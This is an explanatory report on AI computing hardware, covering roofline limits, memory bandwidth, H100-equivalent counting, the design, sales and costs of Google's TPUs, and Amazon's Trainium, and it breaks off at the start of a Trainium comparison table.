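# Hardware beyond GPUs and the growth of AI computing power: custom chips, memory, networks and optics

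## What limits an AI chip and how its power is counted

Training and running AI models takes enormous amounts of arithmetic, and most of it happens on accelerators, chips designed to do it quickly. The best known accelerators are GPUs (graphics processing units), programmable parallel processors that descend from graphics chips. Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD sell the GPUs used in data centres. By late 2025 the five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Nvidia accounted for about half of them and over 66% of their combined computing power. Google came second, chiefly with its own chip, the TPU, and Amazon, AMD and Huawei had smaller shares. The computing power these companies add each quarter has doubled about every nine months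 since 2024.

More and better GPUs explain much of that growth, but an increasing share comes from hardware beyond GPUs. Some of this hardware replaces GPUs, as Google's TPU does. The rest improves the parts around the processor, such as its memory and its links to other chips, which raises the performance of every accelerator, GPUs included. The two kinds are easy to confuse, since a TPU and a GPU may well use memory from the same factory. They are counted differently because a new TPU adds a chip to the world's total, while faster memory lets a chip use more of the arithmetic capacity it already has.

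### What an accelerator does

A language model consists mostly of weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers set during training and arranged in large tables called matrices. The model handles text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Every token becomes a list of numbers, and the accelerator multiplies that list by one matrix after another. To compute each number in the result, it multiplies each input by its own weight and adds up the products, so each weight requires one multiplication and one addition per token. A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs about 140 billion operations for every token it reads or writes. Some large models use only part of their weights for each token, which lowers the count. The operations are simple and mostly independent, so a chip can do many thousands of them at once.

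A custom chip is an accelerator that one large buyer designs for itself or orders from a chip firm. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are the leading examples, and the industry also calls such chips ASICs or XPUs. The technical divide between general-purpose GPUs and chips built purely for matrix arithmetic has mostly gone. Since 2017, Nvidia's GPUs have contained Tensor Cores, which Modal's *GPU Glossary*, a reference work from a cloud company, describes as operating on entire matrices with each instruction. These cores now supply nearly all of a GPU's peak speed. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, runs about 30 times as many 8-bit operations per second through its Tensor Cores as ordinary 32-bit operations, partly because 8-bit numbers are shorter.

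Textbook descriptions of TPUs and GPUs have also converged. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online book *How To Scale Your Model*, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, describes the TPU as a core for matrix multiplication attached to a stack of fast memory. *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026), a set of notes on the same book, describes a modern GPU in nearly the same way, but with many such cores instead of one.

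GPUs still differ from custom AI chips in some ways. Each thread of a GPU program can follow its own instructions, which makes the chip useful for far more than AI. *Hardware Accelerators for Generative AI*, a guide that uses Amazon's chips as its case study, distinguishes custom chips by their co-design, since the makers of a TPU or a Trainium design the chip, software and links together for machine learning. But Nvidia also designs its own links and much of its own software, so the clearest distinction is probably commercial, based on who orders the chip and who can buy it. That distinction is shifting too, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, lists the AI company Anthropic as a direct buyer of TPUs from 2026.

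### Three limits and the roofline rule

Three speeds matter in any accelerator. One is arithmetic speed, which advertisements list first and which is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). Another is memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that the chip can read from its memory. Most accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. The third is the speed of the links to other chips, which matters when a model is too large for one chip or when one chip would take too long.

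Nvidia lists the H100's memory bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes per second and the bandwidth of NVLink, Nvidia's own chip-to-chip connection, as 900 gigabytes per second. It lists the chip's peak arithmetic speed as 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but notes in a datasheet footnote that the figure is half as high "without sparsity". Sparsity here means that half the numbers in a matrix are zeros, in a regular pattern that lets the chip skip them. Ordinary "dense" matrices lack that pattern, so the chip's peak for them is 1,979 trillion.

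How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* estimates how long a job takes from two times: the time to do the arithmetic (the job's operations divided by the chip's FLOP/s) and the time to move the data (bytes divided by bandwidth). A chip can usually do both at once, fetching the next numbers while it multiplies the last ones, so the job takes about as long as the longer of the two. Without any overlap, it takes their sum, which is at most twice as long.

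Whether arithmetic or data movement is the slower depends on a property of the program called arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it does for each byte it moves. That gives the roofline rule:

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

On a graph of attainable speed against intensity, speed rises with intensity until it reaches the chip's peak, then stays flat. The line flattens where intensity equals peak arithmetic speed divided by bandwidth, a ratio that ATPESC (2026), a supercomputing training course at Argonne National Laboratory, calls the "machine balance". For the H100 at 8 bits, this is 1,979 trillion operations per second divided by 3.35 trillion bytes per second, or about 590 operations per byte. A program that does fewer operations per byte leaves some of the arithmetic units idle, so adding more of them would not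 make it faster.

Few programs naturally reach 590 operations per byte. Multiplying two lists of 16-bit numbers and adding up the products takes about half an operation per byte, because the chip uses each number only once. Matrix multiplication does better because it can reuse the weights. If the chip puts B tokens through the same matrix, it reads each weight once and uses it B times. Each 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and is used in 2B operations, so the intensity is about B operations per byte. This approximation ignores the bytes for the tokens, which is fair as long as B is small compared with the dimensions of the matrix. *All About Rooflines* assumes dimensions of more than 8,000 and batches of fewer than 1,024 tokens. By the same reasoning, a TPU v5e, a Google chip from 2023, needs to process about 240 tokens at once to reach full speed, and an H100 needs just under 300.

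The same rule applies to the links between chips, with link bandwidth in place of memory bandwidth. Splitting a model over many chips is therefore worthwhile only if the links are fast enough for the way it is split. How To Scale Your Model gives an example in which two chips split one matrix multiplication. Each chip computes half of every sum and sends its partial results to the other, which adds them up. With the arithmetic speed of a TPU v5e and a link that carries 45 gigabytes per second each way, the chips must do nearly 4,400 operations for every byte they exchange, compared with 240 for every byte they read from their own memory. A larger batch of tokens does not help, because it increases arithmetic and traffic in the same proportion. Only a larger matrix helps, and the side along which the chips split it must exceed about 8,750 numbers.

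### Number formats

Both sides of the roofline depend on how many bits the chip uses for each number. Fewer bits make arithmetic less precise, but AI models tolerate this surprisingly well. As a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the operations per second, and always halves the bytes the chip must move. Over the past decade the common formats went from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower. A good deal of past growth in headline chip speed came from using fewer bits, and chipmakers can't repeat that many more times.

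Switching both the weights and the arithmetic from 16 to 8 bits hardly changes the number of tokens a chip must process at once to reach full speed, because reading the weights and doing the arithmetic both become twice as fast. For the TPU v5e, How To Scale Your Model calculates 240 tokens at 16 bits and 243 at 8 bits. If engineers store the weights in 8 bits but keep the arithmetic at 16, the number falls to 120, because reading takes half as long while the arithmetic takes the same time.

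### Training, prefill and decode

The same chip can hit different limits at different stages of a model's life. In training, developers run huge numbers of tokens through the model at once, then adjust its weights. *All About Rooflines* mentions a batch of 512 texts of 4,096 tokens each on 128 GPUs, or about 16,000 tokens per GPU. That is more than fifty times what an H100 needs to keep its arithmetic units busy, so arithmetic speed is usually the main limit. The links between chips are the next limit, because the chips must keep exchanging results.

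Running a finished model, called inference, is "two tasks in disguise", according to How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference*. *What is your GPU*, an explainer from the Belgian chip research institute imec, describes these tasks as prefill and decode. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, produces the first token of its answer, and stores intermediate results for every token in the KV cache. In decode, it repeatedly uses the newest token and the cache to produce one more token, adding to the cache each time. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the model cannot produce the tokens of a single answer in parallel.

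A prompt of a few hundred tokens is enough to make arithmetic the limit in prefill, as it is in training. *How fast can an LLM go?*, a worked analysis of inference speed, found prefill limited by arithmetic in every configuration of its benchmark, even with one request at a time. Decode for a single user is limited by memory bandwidth instead, because the chip must read all the weights from memory to process each token.

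When an H100 generates text for a single user, reading memory takes far longer than arithmetic. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte (8 bits) each, occupies 70 gigabytes and just fits into the chip's 80 gigabytes of memory. For each token, the chip must read all 70 gigabytes, which takes 20.9 milliseconds at 3.35 terabytes per second, and perform 140 billion operations, which takes 0.07 milliseconds at 1,979 trillion per second. It can therefore produce at most 48 tokens per second for this user, and its arithmetic units work about 0.3% of the time. Doubling the memory bandwidth would make the answer come twice as fast, while doubling the arithmetic speed would make no noticeable difference. The same chip could read a prompt of 4,096 tokens in about 0.3 seconds, but writing that many would take almost a minute and a half.

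Operators get around the waste by serving many users together. The chip reads each weight once and applies it to the newest token of every conversation in the batch. With reading and arithmetic perfectly overlapped, and leaving the KV cache aside, the roofline rule gives these figures for the same model:

| Conversations in the batch | Reading the weights | Arithmetic | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, all users | Share of peak arithmetic |
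|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9 ms | 0.07 ms | 48 | 48 | 0.3% |
| 32 | 20.9 ms | 2.3 ms | 48 | about 1,500 | 11% |
| 295 | 20.9 ms | 20.9 ms | 48 | about 14,100 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 20.9 ms | 70.7 ms | 14 | about 14,100 | 100% |

The two times are equal at 295 conversations, the same threshold that *How fast can an LLM go?* calculates for 8-bit arithmetic. Adding users barely slows responses until that point, after which it slows everyone down without increasing total tokens per second. No batch size gives any one user more than 48 tokens per second, and exceeding that rate requires faster memory or more chips. Eight H100s that each hold an eighth of the weights could read them in 2.6 milliseconds if the links between them are fast enough.

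The KV cache makes the situation a good deal worse than the table shows. *Framing LLM Inference* calculates a cache of 1.34 gigabytes for one prompt of 4,096 tokens in a model with 80 layers. If the 70-billion-parameter model needed as much, the 10 gigabytes left over on the H100 would hold seven such conversations, and 295 of them would take up almost 400 gigabytes. Batching lets users share each reading of the weights, but each conversation has its own cache, and the chip has to read every cache at every step. With long conversations, the chip may therefore run out of memory, or spend most of its time reading caches, well before its arithmetic units are busy.

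### The memory wall

The H100's imbalance is the result of a long trend. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compared the growth of the three speeds over the previous 20 years. Every two years, the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware grew by a factor of 3.0, memory bandwidth by 1.6 and the bandwidth of links between chips by 1.4. Over the two decades, arithmetic speed grew about 60,000 times, memory bandwidth 100 times and link bandwidth 30 times. A program therefore needed roughly 600 times as many operations per byte of memory traffic at the end as at the beginning to keep the arithmetic units busy.

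William Wulf and Sally McKee coined the term "memory wall" in 1995, arguing that if processors and memory both improve exponentially but at different rates, the gap between them grows exponentially too. Gholami and colleagues also measured the effect on an Intel processor. They ran BERT-Base, an older model that takes in a whole text at once, and GPT-2, which writes one token at a time. The two models are about the same size and need about the same number of operations, but GPT-2 took far longer because it had to move far more data. They ran one request at a time, and they note that large batches or long prompts would weaken the effect. They advised chip designers to give up some peak arithmetic speed for a better balance with memory.

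The size of the gap depends on what one counts. Epoch AI's 2023 study of 47 accelerators found that arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth about every 4 years, so arithmetic speed grew about 1.8 times in two years instead of 3.0. Part of the difference is probably due to the study holding the number format fixed at 32 bits, which excludes the large speedup from switching to shorter formats. Both studies found that memory fell behind, but they average over long periods that end before the current chips, and bandwidth may have kept up better since.

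### Counting in H100-equivalents

Adding up the world's AI computing power requires measuring very different chips on one scale. The most common unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. Epoch AI divides the number of dense 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Each Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) equates one H100e to about 1.5 of Amazon's weaker Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and 8-bit operations because the major laboratories now use 8-bit formats for both training and inference.

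The H100e unit counts only peak arithmetic and leaves out the roofline rule's memory bandwidth term. By the figures in How To Scale Your Model, the TPU v6e, a Google chip from 2024, can do 92% as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100, so the two are nearly equal on this kind of scale. But the TPU v6e reads its memory at 1.6 terabytes per second, less than half the H100's rate. That may matter little for training, though in decode with a small batch the TPU v6e would take about twice as long to read the same weights.

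Memory capacity, the links and software quality are missing as well. So is utilisation, the share of the peak that a real job achieves. How To Scale Your Model reports that H100s usually manage 80 to 85% of their stated peak and TPUs around 95%, though it was written at the company that designs the TPU. Utilisation is lower over whole training runs, for which Epoch AI gave a range of 20 to 70% in 2023.

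Epoch AI calls H100e an "imperfect proxy" but defends it by saying that AI chips exist to perform operations. That defence is fair where arithmetic is the limit, and Epoch AI accordingly considers the conversion most accurate for training. The defence is much weaker for decode, where chips may never perform most of the operations counted. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an Inference Performance Index that takes account of memory and the links between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that work through long tasks on their own) grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times.

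## Google's TPU

Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is the most widely used accelerator that is not a GPU. According to *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Google worked out in 2013 that using AI at any scale would mean doubling its number of data centres, and began planning its own chip. Google started using the first TPUs internally in 2015. For years it used them for its own services and rented some out through its cloud, but it now also sells them to other companies, including its direct competitors in AI.

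### How a systolic array works

A TPU does most of its arithmetic in systolic arrays, which are grids of small cells. The chip first loads a weight into each cell, where it stays while the inputs move through the grid from left to right. At each step, a cell multiplies an input by its weight, adds the product to a sum arriving from the cell above, and passes the result down. The arrays are called systolic because data pulses through them steadily, like a heartbeat.

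Real arrays have 128 or 256 cells on each side, but a two-by-two array is enough to show the method. Suppose the weights are 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row, and the chip must process two tokens, (5, 6) and (7, 8). The first number of each token enters the top row. The second enters the bottom row one step later, when the sum from the top row arrives.

| Step | Top left (weight 1) | Top right (weight 2) | Bottom left (weight 3) | Bottom right (weight 4) |
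|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 1 = 5 | idle | idle | idle |
| 2 | 7 × 1 = 7 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 5 + 6 × 3 = **23** | idle |
| 3 | idle | 7 × 2 = 14 | 7 + 8 × 3 = **31** | 10 + 6 × 4 = **34** |
| 4 | idle | idle | idle | 14 + 8 × 4 = **46** |

The results are (23, 34) for the first token and (31, 46) for the second. A processor that fetched both factors separately for each of the eight multiplications would read memory 16 times. The array reads only eight numbers, the four weights and the four inputs, and never sends partial sums back to memory. With a longer stream of tokens, all four cells would be busy at nearly every step.

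The saving grows with the size of the array. In a 256-by-256 array, 65,536 cells multiply at each step, while 256 inputs enter and 256 finished sums leave. That is 128 multiplications for each number that enters or leaves, compared with 64 in a 128-by-128 array. Google used 128-by-128 arrays in its v5 chips and has used 256-by-256 arrays since v6e. Patel and colleagues credit the larger arrays with making v6e's peak speed twice that of v5p, though the two chips have similar silicon areas and are made with the same manufacturing process.

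The array only reduces traffic inside the chip. Its weights still have to come from HBM, so memory still limits decode.

A wide array is also hard to fill. If a matrix is smaller than the array, the TPU's compiler pads it with zeros, and the cells that multiply by zero do no useful work. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026), a later SemiAnalysis study, gives the example of Meta's open model Llama 3 8B. In its attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones, one side of the matrices is only 128 numbers long, so an array 256 wide can reach at most half its peak speed. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss uses 64, which cuts the maximum to a quarter.

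### What Google gives up and gains

Nvidia's matrix units work on much smaller blocks, so a GPU loses almost nothing with these shapes. GPUs also handle irregular work better. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token to only a few of many separate blocks of weights. The chip has to sort the tokens by destination, which TPUs do slowly. Google's engineers have moved much of that work to the SparseCore, a second type of processor on the TPU that handles scattered data, while the systolic arrays keep multiplying.

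Software has probably been the bigger handicap. Most outside developers write their models in PyTorch, a library that runs best on Nvidia's CUDA software, whereas Google built its TPU software around its own library, JAX. A few research teams at Meta ran PyTorch on TPUs from 2020, but Meta cancelled the contracts in 2023 because so few others did the same. As of late 2025, Google had not published the code of its TPU compiler, and Patel and colleagues describe users who could not work out why their programs failed. Google has since developed TorchTPU, which lets developers use a TPU in PyTorch like any other device. In early September 2026 it was still in private testing, with an open release planned for October.

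Even with good general software, a TPU needs a lot of tuning for each model. Ibarra and colleagues describe a case where half of each block of stored KV cache was padding. Google's engineers changed the data layout, which doubled the usable space and raised total output by 16.5% with 128 requests running at once. By their account, moving a model with convenient shapes to a TPU takes weeks, while a model with awkward shapes needs new low-level code before it matches a GPU. A large AI company can afford that work, and Anthropic employs former Google compiler engineers who know the chip well. For a small customer, the work may cost more than the cheaper chip saves.

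In exchange, Google gets a simple chip that runs close to its stated speed. Nvidia and AMD calculate peak speed from the highest clock rate a chip can reach, even if only briefly, but the chip slows down when it draws too much power. According to Patel and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs reached 70-odd percent of their peak in tests designed to favor them, and AMD's MI300 series reached 50 to 70%. Google had less reason to inflate its figures while it was the main user of its own chips. It also preferred modest speeds because a chip that runs at its limits breaks down more often.

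### From the first TPU to Ironwood

The first TPU could only run models that were already trained. The second, in 2017, introduced pods, which are groups of TPUs joined by fast direct links, and Google has built its systems around them since. Until 2023, Google's main AI work was recommending search results and advertisements. This takes much less arithmetic per byte of data than language models do, so the older chips had low peak speeds for their time. Starting with v5, Google made a cheaper "e" version with little memory and a "p" version for training. Ironwood, the seventh generation, replaced both with one large chip made of two halves.

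The table's arithmetic column gives trillions of dense 8-bit operations per second, and its link column gives the total for all of a chip's links in both directions. The power figures are Epoch AI's estimates, and the rest are Google's specifications.

| TPU | Arithmetic | HBM | Memory bandwidth | Links | Largest pod | Rated power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4 (2022) | 275 | 32 GB | 1.2 TB/s | 0.6 TB/s | 4,096 chips | 340 W |
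| v5e (2023) | 394 | 16 GB | 0.8 TB/s | 0.4 TB/s | 256 chips | 225 W |
| v5p (2023) | 918 | 95 GB | 2.8 TB/s | 1.2 TB/s | 8,960 chips | 540 W |
| v6e (2024) | 1,836 | 32 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 0.8 TB/s | 256 chips | 380 W |
| v7, Ironwood (2025) | 4,614 | 192 GB | 7.4 TB/s | 1.2 TB/s | 9,216 chips | 960 W |

Arithmetic speed grew the most from TPU v4 to Ironwood, by a factor of about 17. Memory capacity and bandwidth each grew about sixfold, and link speed doubled. A factor of two in the arithmetic gain comes from the number format, because v4 ran 8-bit numbers no faster than 16-bit ones, while Ironwood runs 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones. With 16-bit numbers, arithmetic speed grew about 8.4 times, not far ahead of memory.

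Ironwood improves on v6e mainly in memory, with 4.5 times the memory bandwidth and 2.5 times the arithmetic throughput. Both chips use about 410 watts per H100e, so by these figures Ironwood's arithmetic is no more energy-efficient. To keep the arithmetic units busy, a program has to do about 1,100 operations per byte read from memory on v6e, but only about 620 on Ironwood, which is close to the H100's figure. This makes Ironwood much better suited to decode.

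### The torus and the eighth generation

The TPUs in a pod form a torus, a grid in which each chip is linked only to its nearest neighbours and the links at each edge wrap round to the opposite edge. In a row of 16 chips, the wraparound link cuts the longest trip from 15 links to eight. The second and third generations used two-dimensional grids, with four neighbours per chip, while v4, v5p and Ironwood use three-dimensional grids, with six.

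Ironwood's building block is a cube of 4 × 4 × 4 chips that fills one rack. Its 64 chips have 384 connections in total. Of these, 288 run inside the rack over circuit boards and copper cables. The other 96, on the cube's outer faces, run over optical fibre to switches that can join any cubes into a larger torus.

Direct links need fewer switches than most other designs, which makes the network cheaper. They also allow much larger groups than the 64 or 72 accelerators that other makers usually join this way. But the largest pods are less useful than their size suggests. As of late 2025 Google offered groups of up to 2,048 chips, and Patel and colleagues argue that the benefit of larger groups falls off at around 8,000 because some chip or link is too often not working.

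The torus's main weakness is the distance between some of its chips. Neighbouring chips can pass partial results round a ring efficiently, but in a torus of 8 × 8 × 16 chips the farthest pair is 16 links apart. This is a problem for mixture-of-experts models, in which any chip may have to send tokens to any other.

Google addressed the problem in its eighth generation, which for the first time has separate designs for training and inference. TPU 8t, the training chip, keeps the torus. TPU 8i, the inference chip, uses a network called Boardfly, in which any two chips in a group of about 1,100 are at most seven links apart. The 8i also doubles Ironwood's link speed, to 2.4 terabytes per second, and adds native 4-bit arithmetic. Google is also releasing chips faster, moving from a new TPU every two years to two in one year, according to Peddie in *Google accelerates TPU cadence for AI*.

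The 8i has 384 megabytes of SRAM, three times as much as Ironwood. Ibarra and colleagues write that Google chose this size to keep the KV cache on the chip. For the 80-layer model in the previous section, this much memory would hold the cache for only about 1,200 tokens, so Google must be counting on models with much smaller caches or on spreading each cache over many chips.

### How many TPUs there are and who buys them

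At the end of 2025 Google held more AI computing power than any other company, mainly because of its TPUs, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's January 2026 table of chip sales shows a total of about 3.1 million H100e of TPUs from late 2022 to early November 2025. In November 2026 Venkat Somala and Josh You estimated in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom, the chip company that helps Google design TPUs and has them made, shipped 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That was twice as much as in the second quarter and almost two thirds of the earlier three-year total.

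Most of the growth over the past year came from better chips. The 2 million H100e represent about 800,000 chips. That is 65% more chips than in the second quarter, but barely more than the 780,000 in the January table for the third quarter of 2025. Most of those older chips were v6e, at 0.9 H100e each, while the average a year later was about 2.5 H100e per chip.

Broadcom's accounts provide a rough check. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports that the company earned $16.7 billion from AI chips in its third fiscal quarter. Custom accelerators made up 73% of that, or about $12.2 billion. If an Ironwood sells for about $12,000, as Epoch AI estimates, 800,000 chips would bring in $9.6 billion, and the other $2.6 billion would come from Broadcom's other customers. That seems plausible, though Broadcom also sells some TPUs in finished racks at a higher price.

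Peddie's *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling* mentions forecasts of about 4 million TPUs for 2026. Those forecasts look high for Broadcom alone, since four quarters at the third quarter's level would total 3.2 million. The Taiwanese chip company MediaTek is responsible for the 8t, which will add to the total. TPUs also ship faster than they are put into operation. Patel and colleagues found that Google's main bottleneck was electricity, and that signing a contract with a new data centre supplier could take up to three years.

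Anthropic is the largest outside customer. In October 2025 it announced a deal for up to a million TPUs, and SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic would buy 400,000 of them and rent the other 600,000 from Google's cloud. The deal covers about 1 gigawatt of capacity in 2026. Broadcom has since agreed to supply about 3.5 gigawatts more from 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*. At the same power per chip, that would power about 3.5 million Ironwoods, or 8 million H100e, though newer chips will presumably use most of the capacity.

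*AI: Google's TPU Moment* (Parekh, 2026) adds up Anthropic's commitments from its stock market listing documents. They include $161.2 billion in TPU leases through Broadcom and $114.5 billion with Google Cloud, and Anthropic estimates that it may spend another $125 to $150 billion on TPU capacity from 2028 to 2031. The total of about $400 billion is roughly half of all the company's computing commitments. This is an upper estimate for TPUs because the Google Cloud contract may cover other services and the 2028 to 2031 spending is only a forecast.

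Other companies followed in October 2026. OpenAI, long one of Nvidia's most important customers, reportedly plans to buy TPUs and has advertised for an engineer to adapt its models to them. Oracle will rent out both eighth-generation chips from 2027 and will be the first large cloud company besides Google to offer them.

### What a TPU costs

These buyers mainly want a lower price. Epoch AI's January table lists Ironwood at $11,737 and 960 watts, and Nvidia's B300, a 2025 GPU, at $43,000 and 1,400 watts. Ironwood's peak speed is 2.33 H100e and the B300's is 2.53, so Ironwood works out to about $5,000 and 410 watts per H100e, compared with $17,000 and 550 watts for the B300. Google therefore seems to pay less than a third as much for the same peak arithmetic.

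The two prices do not cover the same things, though. For the TPU, Epoch AI counts what Google pays Broadcom for the chip and its memory. This excludes Google's own design work, the servers and the network. For the B300, it counts what Nvidia's customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit and the cost of its designers and programmers. Epoch AI estimates the B300 price from the prices of whole racks, so it probably includes some server parts too. The power figures are ratings for the chip alone, not measurements of a working data centre.

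Separating design from profit requires knowing what the chips cost to make. Epoch AI estimates that an Ironwood costs $4,600 to $5,500, which implies that Broadcom keeps somewhat more than half of the price. It estimates about $6,400 for the B200, the B300's predecessor. It gives no figure for the B300, but that chip has about 100 gigabytes more memory, which at $15 per gigabyte would raise the cost to about $7,900.

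| | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed | 2.33 H100e | 2.53 H100e | 2.53 H100e |
| Price | $11,737 | $37,000 | $43,000 |
| Production cost | about $5,050 | about $6,400 | about $7,900 |
| Price per H100e | $5,000 | $14,600 | $17,000 |
| Production cost per H100e | $2,200 | $2,500 | $3,100 |
| Rated power per H100e | 410 W | 475 W | 550 W |

Ironwood is about $12,000 cheaper per H100e than the B300, but only about $1,000 cheaper to make. The other $11,000 is the difference between what Nvidia and Broadcom charge on top of production costs. By this measure, the cheaper design accounts for about 8% of the saving. If Nvidia applied Broadcom's markup, the B300 would cost about $7,300 per H100e and Ironwood would still be $2,200 cheaper. By that measure, the design accounts for 19% of the original gap.

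Even that small saving is mostly due to the B300's extra memory. Compared with the B200, which has the same memory capacity as Ironwood, the difference in production cost is under $400 per H100e and, given the uncertainty in the estimates, could be zero. So the TPU is cheap mainly because Google avoids Nvidia's profit margin. Some of that margin pays for design and software, which Google has to pay for separately, so the true saving is less than $11,000. The TPU's lower power use is a real engineering advantage, but it uses only about 13% less than the B200.

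The gap narrows further in a complete system. Patel and colleagues estimate that owning and running an Ironwood costs Google about 44% less than owning and running a GB200, the server version of the B200. Customers who rent from Google also pay its margin, which reduces their saving to about 30%. Buyers of whole racks save somewhat more. Anthropic's 400,000 chips cost about $10 billion in finished racks, or $10,700 per H100e. Nvidia's GB300 racks, which hold 72 GPUs, reportedly cost $3 million to $4 million, or $16,500 to $22,000 per H100e.

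SemiAnalysis also calculates that Anthropic pays 52% less for each operation its training runs actually use on TPUs than it would on a GB300. This assumes that Anthropic gets 40% of peak speed from its TPUs and would get 30% from the GPUs. With equal utilisation, the saving would be about 37%.

Some Nvidia customers may have saved money without using a TPU. Patel and colleagues claim that OpenAI got about 30% off its Nvidia hardware because it might have switched to TPUs, though they count Nvidia's investment in OpenAI as a discount. If so, the TPU affects the supply of computing power partly by making GPUs cheaper.

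### Claims and tests

All three companies make large claims for their own products. When the big TPU orders became known in November 2025, Nvidia said publicly that it was well ahead of its competitors. Google promises that TPU 8t will deliver 2.8 times the performance per dollar of its predecessor, according to an investor news item, *Google Launches TPU 8t, 8i Chips Targeting Nvidia's $193.7B Data Center Market*. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said in September 2026 that the 8i matches or beats Nvidia's newest GPU, Vera Rubin, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*.

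Few outsiders have tested TPUs, and the chips did poorly in the early tests. In late 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that TPU v6e delivered a fifth of the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GPUs. Patel and colleagues objected that the test used public software only a few months old and a list price of $2.70 per hour that no large customer pays. Both objections are reasonable, but a small customer at the time would have used the same software and perhaps paid a similar price.

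Ibarra and colleagues published the first third-party results for Ironwood in September 2026. They ran Qwen3.5, an open Chinese model with 397 billion parameters, at 8-bit precision on Ironwood, the B200 and the B300, using long prompts and shorter answers. At 100 tokens per second per user, a million tokens cost $0.181 on Ironwood, $0.222 on the B200 and $0.276 on the B300.

At a slower 20 tokens per second for each user, which lets the chip serve more people at once, Ironwood processed 9,364 tokens per second, about 5% more than either GPU. It produced 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200, almost entirely because it cost about 30% less per hour. In most of the other settings, Ironwood was slower than the Nvidia chips and produced more tokens per dollar only because of its lower price. Users also waited longer for an answer to begin. With 256 requests at once, the average wait was 5.4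 seconds on Ironwood, 3.8 on the B200 and 2.4 on the B300.

The test left out some of Nvidia's strengths. Ironwood has no native 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's GPUs do, and they stay ahead when they use it, at some loss of quality. Nvidia's 72-GPU racks can also run prefill and decode on separate chips, which outside users could not yet do well on TPUs. With that method, the GB300 delivered about 30% more per dollar than Ironwood at medium response times, even at Google's own low hourly cost for Ironwood.

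SemiAnalysis measured the speeds independently, but the prices come from its own cost model. Google's engineers had also spent hundreds of hours tuning the software for this one AI model, so a customer with a different model may get much worse results. Ibarra and colleagues expect the 8i to compete with Vera Rubin and plan to compare TPUs and GPUs at 4 bits once they can test it.

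## Amazon's Trainium and the chips of OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft

Trainium is Amazon's counterpart to the TPU. Annapurna Labs, a chip design firm that Amazon bought in 2015, develops it mainly for Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. For years Amazon did not try to match the best GPUs. Trainium2, which launched in late 2024, has about two thirds of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip two years older. Amazon made up for this by using more chips, and in February 2026 it told investors that more than 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed".

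Those chips amount to about 940,000 H100e, a little under a third of the TPU total a few months earlier. In January, Epoch AI had estimated that there were 2.5 million chips, using satellite images of data centres and rough guesses about how much of the supply went to Anthropic. That was almost twice Amazon's own figure, so estimates for companies that don't publish their chip counts may also be far off.

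### Cheap to buy, costly to power

Epoch AI's January 2026 table rates one Trainium2 at 0.674 H100e, $4,000 and 500 watts. Dividing the price and the power by the speed makes it comparable with other chips:

| Chip | Price per H100e | Rated power per H100e |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | $25,000 | 700 W |
| Trainium2 | $5,900 | 740 W |
| B200 | $14,600 | 475 W |
| Ironwood (TPU) | $5,000 | 410 W |

For the same peak arithmetic, Trainium2 costs less than half as much as Nvidia's B200 but uses 56% more power. Ironwood costs less and uses less power, though it came out about a year later.

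The $4,000 is SemiAnalysis's estimate of what each chip costs Amazon, and other buyers couldn't get that price. Amazon does much of the design itself, and its outside partners, Marvell and Alchip, reportedly earn far less from Trainium than Broadcom does from the TPU. Still, the chip isn't especially cheap to make. Nvidia spends about $2,500 per H100e to produce a B200, less than half of what Amazon pays per H100e for Trainium2. Amazon's saving therefore comes from avoiding Nvidia's margin, as Google's mostly does.

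The extra power matters most where electricity is scarce. With 100 megawatts for the chips alone, an operator could run about 135,000 H100e of Trainium2 or 210,000 H100e of B200s. A company that has money but can't get a bigger grid connection would do better with the more expensive B200.

### Memory and the jobs that suit it

Trainium2 looks better when the job depends on memory. The table below uses the makers' specifications for the first three chips. Trainium4 isn't a product yet, so its figures are Trainium3's multiplied by the improvements Amazon has announced. Arithmetic speed is in trillions of dense operations per second.

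| | H100 | Trainium2 | Trainium3 | Trainium4 (planned for 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
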